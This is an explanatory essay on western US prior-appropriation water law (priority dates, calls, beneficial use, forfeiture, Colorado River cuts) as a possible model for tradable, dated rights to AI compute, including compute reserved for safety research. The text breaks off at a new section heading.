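# Western Water Law as a Model for Tradable Rights to Computing Power

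## What is prior appropriation, and why compare computing power with water?

Prior appropriation is the law that governs the use of rivers and streams in much of the western United States. The first person to take water from a stream and put it to a useful purpose holds the better right, and in a dry year may take a full share before later users take any. Lawyers shorten the rule to "first in time, first in right". It developed in the gold camps of California in the 1850s and soon afterwards in the mining and farming districts of Colorado. In the driest states it replaced an older English rule that gave the use of a stream to the owners of its banks.

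Computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), or compute, raises a similar question of who gets it first when there isn't enough for everyone. A government or a company could create compute rights, tradable entitlements to a quantity of compute per year, and rank them by date as western states rank water rights. It could also set some of them aside for safety compute, the compute researchers use to make AI systems safe or to test whether they are. Compute rights are hypothetical, and no government allocates compute this way. Western courts, however, have applied the water rules for some 170 years.

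### Water away from the riverbank

The eastern states followed riparian law (from the Latin *ripa*, a bank). A person who owned land along a stream could use its water and could object if anyone diverted it. People whose land did not touch the stream had no claim to its water. This does little harm where rain and streams are plentiful. In the arid West, streams touch only a small part of the land, so a handful of bank owners could have controlled nearly all the water. Miners also needed water to wash gold out of gravel and to drive the mills that crushed ore, often miles from any stream. Most of the land in California's gold region was public, so there were few bank owners for riparian law to protect.

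A dispute of this kind reached the California Supreme Court in 1855, in *Irwin v. Phillips*. A canal owner had diverted a stream to supply miners elsewhere. Other miners later staked claims along the stream's old course and argued that the common law required the water to flow in its natural channel. Justice Heydenfeldt answered that the common-law rule depended on private ownership of the banks, and no private person owned these. State policy had encouraged people both to dig for gold on public land and to build canals, which the legislature even taxed as property. The two rights were therefore equal, and the earlier claim prevailed. A miner choosing his ground "must take it as he finds it, subject to prior rights". By the same reasoning, if miners on the bank came first, nobody could later divert the water to their harm.

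In 1882, Colorado's Supreme Court extended the rule to private land and to water moved across a watershed. The Left Hand Ditch Company took water from a fork of St. Vrain Creek and carried it into the valley of Left Hand Creek, where farmers used it for irrigation. In 1879 the St. Vrain ran too low to supply both the ditch and the farms along the creek, and some local landowners tore out part of the company's dam. The company sued, and the landowners argued that riparian law had been in force in Colorado until the state constitution of 1876, and that in any case nobody could lawfully take water out of the valley if doing so harmed people along the stream.

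Justice Helm rejected both arguments in *Coffin v. Left Hand Ditch Co.* He wrote that riparian law did not fit such a dry country, and that "imperative necessity" compelled the court to recognise a different doctrine. He also held that a right did not depend on where its holder used the water, since the best soil might lie beside a small stream and barren sand beside a larger one. On the landowners' theory, a newcomer who settled on a stream in 1875 could have ruined ten-year-old farms in the next valley.

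In 1886, the California Supreme Court upheld riparian rights in *Lux v. Haggin*. It held that owners of land along a stream have property in its water, which a company may take only for a public use and with compensation. The Pacific coast states have kept some mixture of riparian rights and prior appropriation, while the drier interior states followed Colorado and abolished riparian rights.

In its modern form prior appropriation has five parts:

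- The water itself is a public resource, and private holders own only a right to use it.
- Each right carries a priority date, which fixes its place in line during a shortage.
- A right extends only to beneficial use, meaning a use that the law accepts as worthwhile and not wasteful.
- A holder who leaves a right unused for long enough can lose it.
- A holder may sell a right, and the buyer keeps the old priority date, provided that the sale harms no other holder.

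### What the rule of priority was for

In *Appropriation as Agrarianism*, the legal scholar David Schorr (2005) uses the Colorado records to argue that most admirers and critics of prior appropriation have mistaken its purpose. They describe it as a frontier invention that turned a shared resource into secure private property for the sake of growth. Historians usually trace the doctrine to codes that miners drew up for their districts, and Schorr read 91 of these codes, from 78 districts. Only eleven mention priority in connection with water, while twelve required miners to divide the water proportionately, and six do both. Limits on how much any one person could claim were much more common.

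In 1859, the Gregory Diggings, northwest of Denver, grew from a handful of prospectors to some 5,000 people in about a month. The miners there resolved to respect priority of claims, but also that when two parties wanted the same stream for quartz mining, neither could use more than half of it. A miner could take one claim of each type from the public land and had to begin work within ten days or lose the claim.

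Schorr reads the *Coffin* decision the same way. If the landowners had won, a company could have bought up riverside land and ousted farmers who had been irrigating for years. On this view, the court mainly wanted to open the water to everyone who could use it. Priority was secondary and practical, because equal shares for all comers would have shrunk with each arrival until none was worth having. Four months later, the same court added that an appropriator may not take more than his own land needs. The state constitution fits this reading fairly well. In the text quoted by the Colorado State Archives, the right to divert unappropriated water "shall never be denied", and priority applies only among people who use water for the same purpose. Households rank above all other users, and farms above factories.

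Some of the evidence fits the thesis poorly. The mining codes generally let a miner buy as many claims as he could pay for, so they limited concentration when claims were first taken but hardly at all afterwards. Schorr leaves open whether the doctrine kept its egalitarian promise. He also found minutes showing that the county board approved the Left Hand ditch in 1863 on the condition that the company take no water from the St. Vrain when people there needed it for milling, mining or irrigation. Helm described a universal respect for earlier appropriations in those years, but on that creek, at least, the board seems to have put local needs ahead of priority in time.

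Economists emphasize how prior appropriation encouraged investment. Leonard and Libecap (2019), in *Collective Action by Contract*, estimate that it doubled spending on irrigation works and contributed between 3% and 21% of western states' income in 1930, compared with what riparian law would have produced. They argue that a right to a definite amount of water, safe from later claimants, gave irrigators with different land and means a basis for contracts to build together. To study this, they assembled records of more than 7,000 Colorado water rights.

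The range is wide, and the comparison is with a hypothetical West. But their finding is about the doctrine's effects and Schorr's is about its aims, so both may be right. Priority dates protect people who invest early, while limits on quantity and the loss of unused rights protect people who come later. Copying only the priority dates would therefore favour incumbents.

### Compute and who holds it

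An AI model is, in effect, a large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using large amounts of data until the model performs well. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the finished numbers to respond to a request. Both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, which specialised chips carry out in data centres. One can measure computing power in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or arithmetic operations. The number of chips is like a stream's rate of flow, and the number of chip-hours is like the volume of water that has flowed past.

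Because chips differ, the research group Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the H100, a chip made by Nvidia, according to the maximum operations per second in their specifications. The conversion is approximate, since chips also differ in memory and in the stability of their software, and it works best for training. On this measure Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

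| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals are wide enough that the order of the first two is uncertain. OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years, and in 2025 the company used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve users.

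The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, which would give these developers a little under two fifths of the total. That estimate assumes that chips are first used three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, the world total drops to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half.

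Most of these developers do not own the machines they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies like these. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100 equivalents from a competitor, xAI (now SpaceXAI). The large owners are somewhat like riverside landowners under riparian law, because other people reach the resource through them, although the companies bought their machines and a river occurs naturally.

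### Grounds for the comparison

Compute is a rival good, meaning that while a chip is running one job, nobody else can use it. For much of 2026 it was also scarce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. By May the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% in the year, according to Epoch AI.

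The shortage also affected teams inside the richest companies. In *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) report that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

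The market for computing power, like a river, can change quickly. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. The resemblance to drought and flood is loose, because chips do not dry up, and the world's stock of them roughly tripled in 2025. Shortages and surpluses arise as the balance between that stock and demand shifts. The effect on a user at the back of the queue is much the same, since claims exceed supply in some months but not in others.

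Like water rights, claims to computing power can also outlast their usefulness. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who described start-ups that appeared to have committed to more servers than they could use. Water law frees unused water for others by letting unused rights lapse. The rental market was already achieving some of this for servers, since developers could rent out their surplus. A team inside a company usually cannot keep the rent, so it may have less reason to give up chips it has stopped using.

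The legal case for the comparison is weaker than the economic one. Heydenfeldt could rank the canal owner and the miners by date because none of them owned the stream or its banks. Most computing power is private property, and its owner decides by contract who uses it. Rights ranked by date would therefore arise most naturally where many users share computing power controlled by a single body, and there are three plausible places for such an arrangement.

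Tradable rights to computing power could be used inside a company, where executives now divide the chips among teams and could instead grant each team a dated, tradable share. This would need no legislation, but teams would have to rely on the executives to honour the shares. Such rights could also be used in a public computing programme, in which a government pays for machines and grants researchers time on them. This arrangement would be closest to the one in Colorado's constitution, because researchers would hold private rights to use a public resource.

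Dated rights could also arise under a national or international limit on compute. The law would then make permits to use compute scarce, even if chips stood idle, and researchers have already proposed tradable permits of this kind. If regulators dated the permits by first use, most of the senior rights would go to the developers in the table above. According to Schorr, Colorado's miners wrote their codes to prevent a similar concentration.

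## Who gets water in a dry year?

When a stream carries enough for everyone, priority dates make no difference. In a shortage, how much water a holder receives depends on the date of the right, the size of the older rights, and the amount of water in the stream.

### How a right is written and how a call works

A water right specifies the date of the first diversion, the place where the water leaves the stream, the place where the holder uses it, and the approved use (Smith 2019, *Communal Governance and Private Ownership of Water Rights*). It also specifies a quantity. For water taken directly from a stream, this is a rate, usually in cubic feet per second. For a reservoir, it is a volume in acre-feet. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre of land one foot deep (about 1,233 cubic metres). A farmer might hold a right to two cubic feet per second from a particular creek, taken through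 a particular headgate to irrigate 80 acres of hay, with a priority date of 1 May 1880. Taking water at that rate for a full day would supply about four acre-feet.

The quantity is a ceiling. It does not promise that the water will be there, and a holder who is short has to make a call. In Colorado, where state officials known as water commissioners supervise the streams, a call works roughly as follows:

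1. The senior holder finds too little water at the headgate and asks the commissioner for the rest.
2. The commissioner checks that the shortage is real and that the holder can use the water now.
3. The commissioner closes the most junior headgate upstream, then the next most junior, and continues until the senior right is full.
4. If the released water would sink into the streambed before it reached the senior holder, the commissioner lets the juniors carry on. Lawyers call this a futile call.
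5. When the stream rises, the juniors reopen in order of seniority.

When a senior makes a call, only juniors upstream have to stop diverting, because users downstream cannot take water before it reaches the senior's headgate. Without calls, the user furthest upstream would get water first in every drought, regardless of priority dates. Abrams (2019), in *Prior Appropriation and the Commons*, says the doctrine succeeded mainly by giving a downstream senior a legal remedy against an upstream junior who interferes, which ended uncontrolled competition for water. The remedy depends on someone measuring the water and having the power to shut a gate.

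### Three rights on one stream

Suppose three farms hold water rights of 40 units (dated 1880), 30 units (1905) and 50 units (1950). The two farms with the later rights are upstream, and no water returns to the stream after use. The rights total 120 units, so even a flow of 100 can't fill them all. The table compares strict priority with a rule that cuts every right by the same percentage.

| Flow | Rule | 1880 right (40) | 1905 right (30) | 1950 right (50) |
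|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Strict priority | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | Equal percentage cut | 33.3 | 25 | 41.7 |
| 60 | Strict priority | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | Equal percentage cut | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| 35 | Strict priority | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | Equal percentage cut | 11.7 | 8.8 | 14.6 |

At a flow of 60, calls shut off the 1950 farm completely, and the 1905 farm gets only two thirds of its right. At a flow of 35, even the holder of the oldest right gets less than the full amount, and a call can't help because all the newer rights are already shut off.

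A right can therefore yield much less water than its paper amount. If the three flows are equally likely, strict priority gives the 1880 farm an average of 38.3 units a year, or 96% of its paper right. The 1905 farm averages 16.7 units (56%), and the 1950 farm, which has the largest paper right, averages only 10 units (20%). With equal percentage cuts, all three would average 54%. A buyer of the 1950 right would need to study the river's flow records as carefully as the document that defines the right.

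In general, let *A* be the total of all rights senior to a particular holder's, and *a* the size of that holder's own right. The holder gets nothing until the flow exceeds *A*, then everything above *A*, up to a maximum of *a*. Later claims don't change this amount. If a fourth farm claimed 40 units, the 1880 farm would still take its 40 at a flow of 60. Under equal percentage cuts, the new claim would reduce the 1880 farm's share from 20 to 15.

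### Risk and trade

Strict priority concentrates the risk of drought on the most recent arrivals. *Appropriative Water Rights and the Efficient Allocation of Resources* (Burness and Quirk, 1979), the classic economic analysis of this, models identical farms for which each extra unit of water is worth a little less than the one before. The first unit on a dry field is then worth more than the last unit on a wet one, so the farms together produce most when they share equally. Strict priority prevents equal sharing in dry years, when it matters most.

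Trade can repair the loss. In an invented example, two identical farms can each use 40 units of water, but only 40 are available in total. Each farm earns ten times the square root of the water it gets. Under strict priority, the senior farm takes all 40 units and earns about 63, while the junior earns nothing. If they shared equally, each would earn about 45, or 89 together. Giving up 20 units would reduce the senior farm's earnings by about 18, and the junior would pay up to 45 for them. Any price in between leaves both better off. After the trade, each farm has 20 units, as under equal sharing, and the priority date determines only who pays whom.

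The inefficiency thus comes from priority without a working market. Smith points out that western water markets are usually thin because moving water and getting a sale approved are expensive. He also summarises a second result from Burness and Quirk, that under strict priority farmers build more diversion capacity than the stream's expected flow justifies.

Smith extended the model to proportional sharing, which has drawbacks of its own. Total capacity would be even larger than under strict priority, because a newcomer takes part of everyone else's water and so finds it worthwhile to build when a junior rights holder would not. Equal sharing can also fail badly in a severe drought if crops need a minimum amount of water. Suppose each of the three farms in the table needs 20 units to harvest anything. At a flow of 35, one farm can harvest under strict priority, but none can under equal cuts.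 Some computing work may be similar, since an experiment that needs a certain number of chips at once cannot run on a third of them.

Giving the first settlers more of the water makes sense if they took the best land, but the advantage of that land may not last. Most of the oldest rights belong to ranches and farms, while the cities and industries that now earn more from water tend to hold junior ones.

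Hispanic settlers in northern New Mexico built community ditches called acequias and shared shortages by custom. When Colorado Territory was created in 1861, a few of these ditches fell on the Colorado side of the new border, where priority later became the law. This split allowed a partial test of the two rules. Smith used satellite images from 1984 to 2011 to compare the Colorado ditches with ditches in the Taos Valley of New Mexico. An extra unit of water generally added more to crop growth where farmers shared, though not during drought. In data from 1930, however, the Colorado ditches had attracted more investment. These results are preliminary and come from two neighbouring valleys, but the drought exception would be expected if crops need a minimum amount of water.

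The investment result also agrees with Leonard and Libecap, who found lower economic returns where older sharing customs prevailed over priority claims. Priority seems better at getting ditches built, but once they exist, sharing seems to divide the water better in an ordinary year.

Australia has tried to combine the two. In the Murray–Darling Basin, its main irrigation region, each holder owns a share of the available water, and nobody has a priority date. State authorities announce during the season what percentage of their entitlements holders will receive. New South Wales also divides entitlements into classes and serves "high security" holders before "general security" ones. If the 1880 farm were in the first class and the other two in the second, a flow of 60 would give them 40, 7.5 and 12.5 units. Holders of proportional shares can still receive nothing, as general-security holders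 on the New South Wales side of the Murray did in the worst years of the 2000s drought. But proportional shares are easier to trade, because units within a class and a connected stretch of river are much alike, whereas each Colorado right has its own date and therefore its own yield.

### Securing a date before anything is built

A long canal can take years to dig, and few people would pay for one if a neighbour with a small ditch could take the water first. Western courts solved this problem with a rule called relation back. Once the water is in use, the priority date goes back to the builder's first real step, such as a survey that others could see, provided that the builder worked with reasonable diligence. A company that surveyed its route in 1900 and delivered water in 1908 would rank ahead of a farmer who began irrigating in 1904. In states that issue permits, the priority date is normally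 the date of the application.

During construction, a Colorado builder can hold a conditional right, which reserves a place in line but delivers no water. This burdens everyone behind the builder, who cannot tell whether the project will ever take its share. The law limits that burden by requiring diligence. In *Ophir Silver Mining Co. v. Carpenter* (1869), Nevada's Supreme Court required only effort that was "usual, ordinary, and reasonable", but it did not accept the ditch owner's ill health as an excuse for long delay. Colorado now requires holders to show a water court every six years that they are making progress, or lose the right.

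A diligence requirement alone would not stop someone from reserving water just to resell it. The Vidler Tunnel Water Company wanted a conditional right to store about 156,000 acre-feet in a mountain reservoir. It hoped to sell the water to cities east of the Rockies but had no firm contracts with them. In 1979, Colorado's Supreme Court rejected the claim, writing that the state constitution "guarantees a right to appropriate, not a right to speculate". An applicant must have its own use for the water or a binding agreement with someone who does.

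In 2005 the same court applied this reasoning to existing rights. An investment company, High Plains, had bought a large block of shares in an irrigation canal on the Arkansas River and asked to change the use of the water from farming to any of more than 50 purposes in any of 28 counties. The court refused because the company could not say who would use the water or where, and buying rights with an old priority date did not entitle it to hold the water while it looked for a customer.

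Colorado's rules are looser for cities. A public water supplier can claim water for future residents without a contract for each use, though since 2007 the courts have required a reasonable planning period and credible population forecasts. This is sensible, since a city cannot sign contracts with people who have not moved there yet, but it lets the best-organised claimants reserve water decades ahead. Abrams calls the record of the rules against speculation "checkered". He also argues that priority itself encourages people to develop water quickly and claim as much as possible, because they keep whatever they secure in perpetuity.

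Computing has similar delays, since developers order chips and plan data centres well before they can use them. A system that dated compute rights from the order or plan, instead of from first use, would need an equivalent of the diligence hearing and the *Vidler* rule.

### Priority on paper

Officials often avoid enforcing priority strictly. Steve Reynolds, who ran New Mexico's water administration for decades, reportedly thought priority was a silly way to divide a shortage and ignored it. Tarlock (2001), in *The Future of Prior Appropriation in the New West*, calls priority a "shadow doctrine". In the twentieth century the federal government built large reservoirs that stored water from wet years for dry ones. The reservoirs did more than the law to make rights dependable, and holders seldom had to demand that neighbours with newer rights stop taking water. Tarlock expected priority to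 survive as the default rule for small disputes, as the threat that keeps people negotiating in large ones, and as a measure of compensation when water is transferred.

In California, enforcement has been weak even when officials wanted to act. During the 2015 drought, the state's water board ordered holders of some very old rights to stop diverting water. In 2022 an appeals court ruled that the statute the board had relied on gave it no such power over valid rights from before 1914, when the modern permit system began. That August, ranchers on the Shasta River defied a state order to keep water in the river for salmon and pumped for about a week. The whole group was fined $4,000, less than it would have cost them to obey the order. Legislators have since raised the penalties.

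California has also granted rights to far more water than it has. Grantham and Viers (2014), in *100 Years of California's Water Rights System*, compared the state's appropriative rights with natural river flows. The rights totalled about 400 billion cubic metres a year, roughly five times the average annual runoff. In some major river basins, they reached ten times the natural supply.

These figures somewhat overstate the conflict, because a right records the most its holder may take, and one user's return flow can supply the next. Over-allocation also doesn't break the rule of priority, which is designed to rank more claims than a river can meet. The 1950 farm in the example has a valid right that usually yields little water. But officials can rank claims only if they know who is taking how much, and Grantham and Viers found California's records inaccurate and incomplete. A state with such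 records cannot easily tell which junior rights holders to shut off.

### The Colorado River

The largest test of priority in the West is now under way on the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in seven states. The states limited the rule there a century ago. In June 1922 the US Supreme Court applied priority between Wyoming and Colorado in a dispute over another river, and the slower-growing states upstream feared that California would claim most of the Colorado by using it first. In the Colorado River Compact, signed that November, the states agreed to divide the water by quantity. The four upper states together got 7.5 million acre-feet a year, and the three lower states together got the same amount. A treaty later promised Mexico another 1.5 million.

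Those promises total 16.5 million acre-feet, but the river has averaged only about 12 million a year since 2000. *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water* (Gardner, 2026) lists over-allocation, thinner snowpack and greater evaporation among the causes of the decline. Snider (2026) explains in *The West's moment of reckoning is here on the Colorado River* that water managers covered the gap for two decades by draining the two main reservoirs. In August 2026 the Interior Department (2026) announced that both had just fallen to record lows.

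Priority still matters among the three lower states. When Congress approved a canal to carry river water to Phoenix and Tucson in 1968, it ranked the canal behind California's 4.4 million acre-feet, so Arizona faces cuts first. The canal has carried about 1.5 million acre-feet in normal years, which means Arizona could in principle lose a very large amount of water before California lost any.

The federal plan for 2027 and 2028 did not go that far. It cuts the three states' use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego region in 'good shape' despite Colorado River water cuts*). Arizona loses 760,000 of this, about 27% of its supply from the river (ABC15, 2026, *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%*). California and Nevada lose the other 490,000. An equal percentage cut would have taken about 467,000 from Arizona, while strict priority could have taken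 nearly all 1.25 million. Arizona's cut falls between the two, somewhat closer to the equal percentage.

*Arizona, California and Nevada would share cuts under federal proposal* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the four upper states avoided mandatory cuts for the time being. California's chief negotiator argued that the upper states should contribute too. *Interior advances Colorado River plan with 'draconian' cuts for Arizona* (Snider, 2026) reports that Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, objected to her state taking most of the reductions. She preferred a proposal from the three lower states, which had agreed to specific cuts, some of them dependent on federal money.

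Payments have achieved much of what calls would achieve on a small stream. The Biden administration offered more than $1 billion to compensate users in the lower states for taking less water, and in 2026 the Trump administration spent hundreds of millions more on paying farms and cities to forgo it. Strict priority would have required no payments, since a junior who loses water in a shortage has no claim to compensation. This fits Tarlock's account well. The possibility that priority will be enforced strengthens some parties in the talks, but governments have so far preferred to pay for cooperation.

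The dispute has gone to court despite that preference. Nevada sued in August because, under one scenario in the federal plan, it could lose 71% of its allocation from the river, which supplies 90% of greater Las Vegas's drinking water. The suit mostly concerns how the government made its decision, so a ruling might leave the question of priority open (Rothberg 2026, *The Colorado River enters the courts*). Arizona joined the suit in October (Myskow 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*).

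By early December, a draft agreement among the three lower states had reached the federal government, but California's large farm and city water agencies still disagreed about cutbacks, according to *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (Hager, 2026). California ranked those agencies in 1931. Its farm districts come before the Metropolitan Water District, which supplies Los Angeles and San Diego, so the cities would take the first cuts under strict priority.

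## What counts as using water, and when is an unused right lost?

Even senior rights, such as those of California's farm districts, remain limited to beneficial use. When a holder loses all or part of a right through waste or non-use, everyone with a more junior right benefits.

### Kinds of use and amounts of water

Colorado's legislature defines beneficial use in *C.R.S. Section 37-92-103* as the amount of water that is "reasonable and appropriate under reasonably efficient practices" for achieving the purpose of the right without waste. Wyoming's statute makes beneficial use "the basis, the measure and limit" of the right. Beneficial use therefore determines which kinds of use can support a right and limits how much water each use can claim. Macdonnell (2015), in *Prior Appropriation*, traces the requirement to the mining camps, where it distinguished people who wanted to use the water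 from people who diverted a stream only to dig in its bed.

The list of acceptable uses has grown. Early appropriators mostly claimed water for mines, mills, farms and homes, and they generally regarded water left in a river as waste. Colorado's definition now also covers storing water for firefighting, recreation, fish or wildlife, as well as minimum flows that the state claims to protect streams and lakes. A city, county or water district can also claim the flow through a kayak course. The course must have structures that concentrate the current, which the law treats as a diversion although the water never leaves the river. The right covers only the minimum flow needed for reasonable boating in boats without motors, normally from April to early September.

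Officials occasionally rank accepted uses against one another. In a 1910 New Mexico case, the state engineer rejected an application for water in favour of a later one that proposed a more beneficial use. During California's most recent drought, the state water board cut off appropriators in order of priority but exempted 50 gallons per person per day for drinking, cooking and sanitation. Cassell (2026) argues that the board in effect declared farming and industry less beneficial than basic human needs, regardless of when the rights were acquired. Most western states allow officials to consider the public interest when they grant a right, but Macdonnell found that they had made little use of this power, partly because legislatures rarely told them what to consider.

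Several states limit the amount with a standard called the duty of water, the quantity a crop needs when the farmer irrigates carefully. Elwood Mead, Wyoming's first state engineer, measured what irrigated farms required, and in 1890 the legislature capped new rights at one cubic foot per second for every 70 acres. Idaho's standard for new irrigation rights is one cubic foot per second for every 50 acres. The hay farmer in the earlier example, with two cubic feet per second for 80 acres, would get about 1.1 in Wyoming and 1.6 in Idaho.

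California's constitution goes further and requires every use to be reasonable as well as beneficial. Gomberg (2026), an adviser to an environmental group, explains that the state water board, the legislature and the courts decide what is reasonable. The answer can depend on other people's needs, so an irrigation method that harmed nobody when the valley was empty may become unreasonable once a city or a salmon run depends on the same river.

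### Why courts rarely find waste

Judges have usually measured waste against local custom, so a leaky ditch generally doesn't count as waste where most ditches leak. Freyfogle (1996), in *Water Rights and the Common Wealth*, cites a 1909 Colorado decision that an irrigation company had no duty to line its ditch.

In the 1971 California case *Erickson v. Queen Valley Ranch*, the plaintiffs brought water from Morris Creek to their land through two and a half miles of bare earth ditch, and five sixths of it evaporated or soaked into the ground on the way. The trial judge found this loss reasonable because neighbouring ditches were similar. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding, objecting that the judge had put a "seal of judicial approval" on an inefficient way to move water, as quoted in a talk that Maven's Notebook reported in *California Water Law Symposium* (2015).

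According to LexPlug's *Department of Ecology v. Grimes*, Washington's Supreme Court similarly held in 1993 that custom is relevant but does not excuse waste, and that courts may use scientific data and expert testimony to work out how much water a reasonably efficient farm would need.

Such rulings are exceptions. Janet Neuman's article *Beneficial Use, Waste, and Forfeiture* (Lewis & Clark Law School, 1998) is the standard study of the subject. It examined why the doctrine had failed to make water use efficient and argued that courts, legislatures and agencies would all have to tighten it. Neuman proposed that users meet a standard based on the best practicable conservation technology. Seventeen years later, Macdonnell wrote that no court had adopted a best-practice test and no legislature had required existing users to become more efficient.

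Abrams concludes that officials almost everywhere under-enforce the rules against waste, or don't enforce them at all. The original purposes of the beneficial use doctrine partly explain why. Neuman identified three, which were to prevent speculation and monopoly, to get the most use out of scarce water, and to let users decide for themselves when to improve their methods, except in extreme cases. The third conflicts with the second, and courts have mostly deferred to the users. Macdonnell adds that judges lack the technical knowledge to second-guess irrigation practices, and that legislators may not want to impose the cost of new equipment on farmers. Tarlock thinks large reservoirs also played a part, by making priority easier to ignore and encouraging officials to neglect beneficial use as well.

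What counts as waste is also unclear. Pappas, in *Anti-Waste*, finds that American law draws on five values to define it: economic efficiency, human flourishing, the interests of future generations, stability and ecology. A leaky ditch is wasteful in terms of efficiency, but its seepage may feed a wetland or return to the river and supply a neighbour, so ecology and stability could favour leaving it alone. A numerical rule avoids some of these arguments. Nevada's rule for artesian wells, listed in the State of Oregon's *"Waste of Water" Definitions across the Western United States*, limits losses in a canal or ditch to 20% of the water from the well, whereas the ditch in *Erickson* lost 83%.

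### Abandonment and forfeiture

Courts seldom reduce a right because its holder uses too much water, but they do end rights that go unused. Before western states wrote water codes, a holder could lose a right only by abandonment, which requires both non-use and an intent to give up the right. Most states, though not Colorado, later added forfeiture, which requires only non-use for a fixed period. Both rules can apply to part of a right, so a farmer who has used only 28 units of a 40-unit right may lose the other 12.

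The table compares three states. Its sources are a legal survey by Richmond, Mandell-Rice and Lipinski, *The Purposeful Tension Within the Doctrine of Beneficial Use*; the Revised Code of Washington's *Relinquishment of right for abandonment or failure to beneficially use without sufficient cause* (2019); and guidance from the Washington State Department of Ecology.

| | Colorado | Idaho | Washington |
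|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Abandonment | Forfeiture | Forfeiture, under the name "relinquishment" |
| Period of non-use | Ten years creates a presumption | Five years | Five years in a row |
| Does intention matter? | Yes | No | No, but the non-use must be voluntary |
| Some accepted excuses | Approved conservation programmes; legal or financial obstacles | Low mineral prices that close a mine; deposit in the state's water bank | A fixed plan to develop the water within 15 years; deposit in the state's water trust |

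Colorado law presumes that a holder has abandoned a water right after ten years without using it, if water was available and the holder needed it. The holder can rebut the presumption by explaining the non-use or showing an intention to resume. Anyone who claims that a neighbour has abandoned a right generally has to prove it on the balance of the evidence, although some Colorado courts have required stronger proof. Idaho always requires clear and convincing evidence of forfeiture.

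Every ten years, state engineers in Colorado list the water rights that they believe the holders have abandoned. Under *C.R.S. Section 37-92-401*, they must first investigate the circumstances of each partly or wholly unused right. Holders can object, and nobody loses a right until a water court confirms the list. The most recent cycle began in July 2020, and seventeen months later the Colorado Division of Water Resources published its *Final Revised Abandonment List of Water Rights in Water Division 1* (2021), which covers the northeast of the state.

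The courts have been lenient with holders who kept open the possibility of using their rights later. In 1973 Colorado's Supreme Court ruled that a steel company had abandoned water rights for a mine after 54 years without use, rejecting its argument that mining had been unprofitable. The same court later stressed that the company had dismantled its waterworks and never tried to lease or sell the rights. In a 1982 case, a holder that had used no water for 20 years, but had not needed any, kept its right.

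Idaho's five-year limit looks much stricter, but under an unusual exception, a holder who starts using the water again before anyone else claims it recovers the whole right with its original date. The state's Supreme Court applied this exception in 2003 to rights that had been idle for more than 20 years, and it required the opponents to prove that the exception did not apply. The legislature wrote the exception into statute in 2020.

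### The farmer who saves water

The rule that frees unused water can also discourage people from saving it. Suppose a farmer replaces a leaky ditch with a pipe and can then irrigate the same field with less stream water. After ten years, the records will show that part of the right went unused. According to KUNC's *When It Comes To Water Rights* (2020), fear of the list is strong in rural Colorado, and farmers tell stories of neighbours who lost rights because the notice went to an old address. Some lawyers have advised clients to take their full entitlement whether they need it or not.

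Colorado water officials say this advice is wrong. Waskom, Rein and colleagues (2016) point out in *How Diversion and Beneficial Use of Water Affect the Value and Measure* that when an owner asks a court to move a right to a new use, the court measures the right by consumptive use, the part of the diverted water that did not return to the stream. For a farm, this is roughly the water the crop used, and it cannot exceed what the crop needed, however much the farmer diverted. If *d* is the amount diverted, *e* the fraction that reaches the crop and *c* the crop's requirement, the court counts the smaller of *d* × *e* and *c*.

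In an invented example, a hay field requires 100 acre-feet a season and the ditch loses half its water:

| Practice | Diverted | Reaches the crop | Counts towards the right's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ditch | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Leaky ditch, extra water taken for the record | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Piped ditch that loses a fifth | 125 | 100 | 100 |
| Piped ditch, crop that needs less water | 87.5 | 70 | 70 |

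The farmer gains nothing from the extra 100 acre-feet in the second row. Officials may order the farmer to stop taking them, and a court will either ignore them as waste or require any later buyer to replace the water that used to run back to the river. A farmer who pipes the ditch keeps the full measured value.

The reply is right about the second and third rows but doesn't help with the fourth. A farmer who grows a crop that needs less water, or leaves a field unplanted, does reduce consumptive use and may have less to sell later. Waskom and colleagues acknowledge this and also concede that a long record of smaller diversions could eventually count as evidence of intent to abandon the right, even if better equipment was the cause. Their argument depends on officials being able to spot excess diversions, but one water commissioner may have hundreds of headgates to visit in a season.

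Even if no one ever lost a right, the farmer who pays for the pipe would not get to keep the water it saves. The right covers particular land, so the farmer cannot use the saved water on new fields, and it goes to the next user in line. On a river with more claims than water, that user will probably consume it. For this reason, Casado Pérez argues in *Inefficient Efficiency* (2016) that better irrigation equipment alone will not reduce water consumption and that states need to redefine the rights.

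### Treating saved water as used

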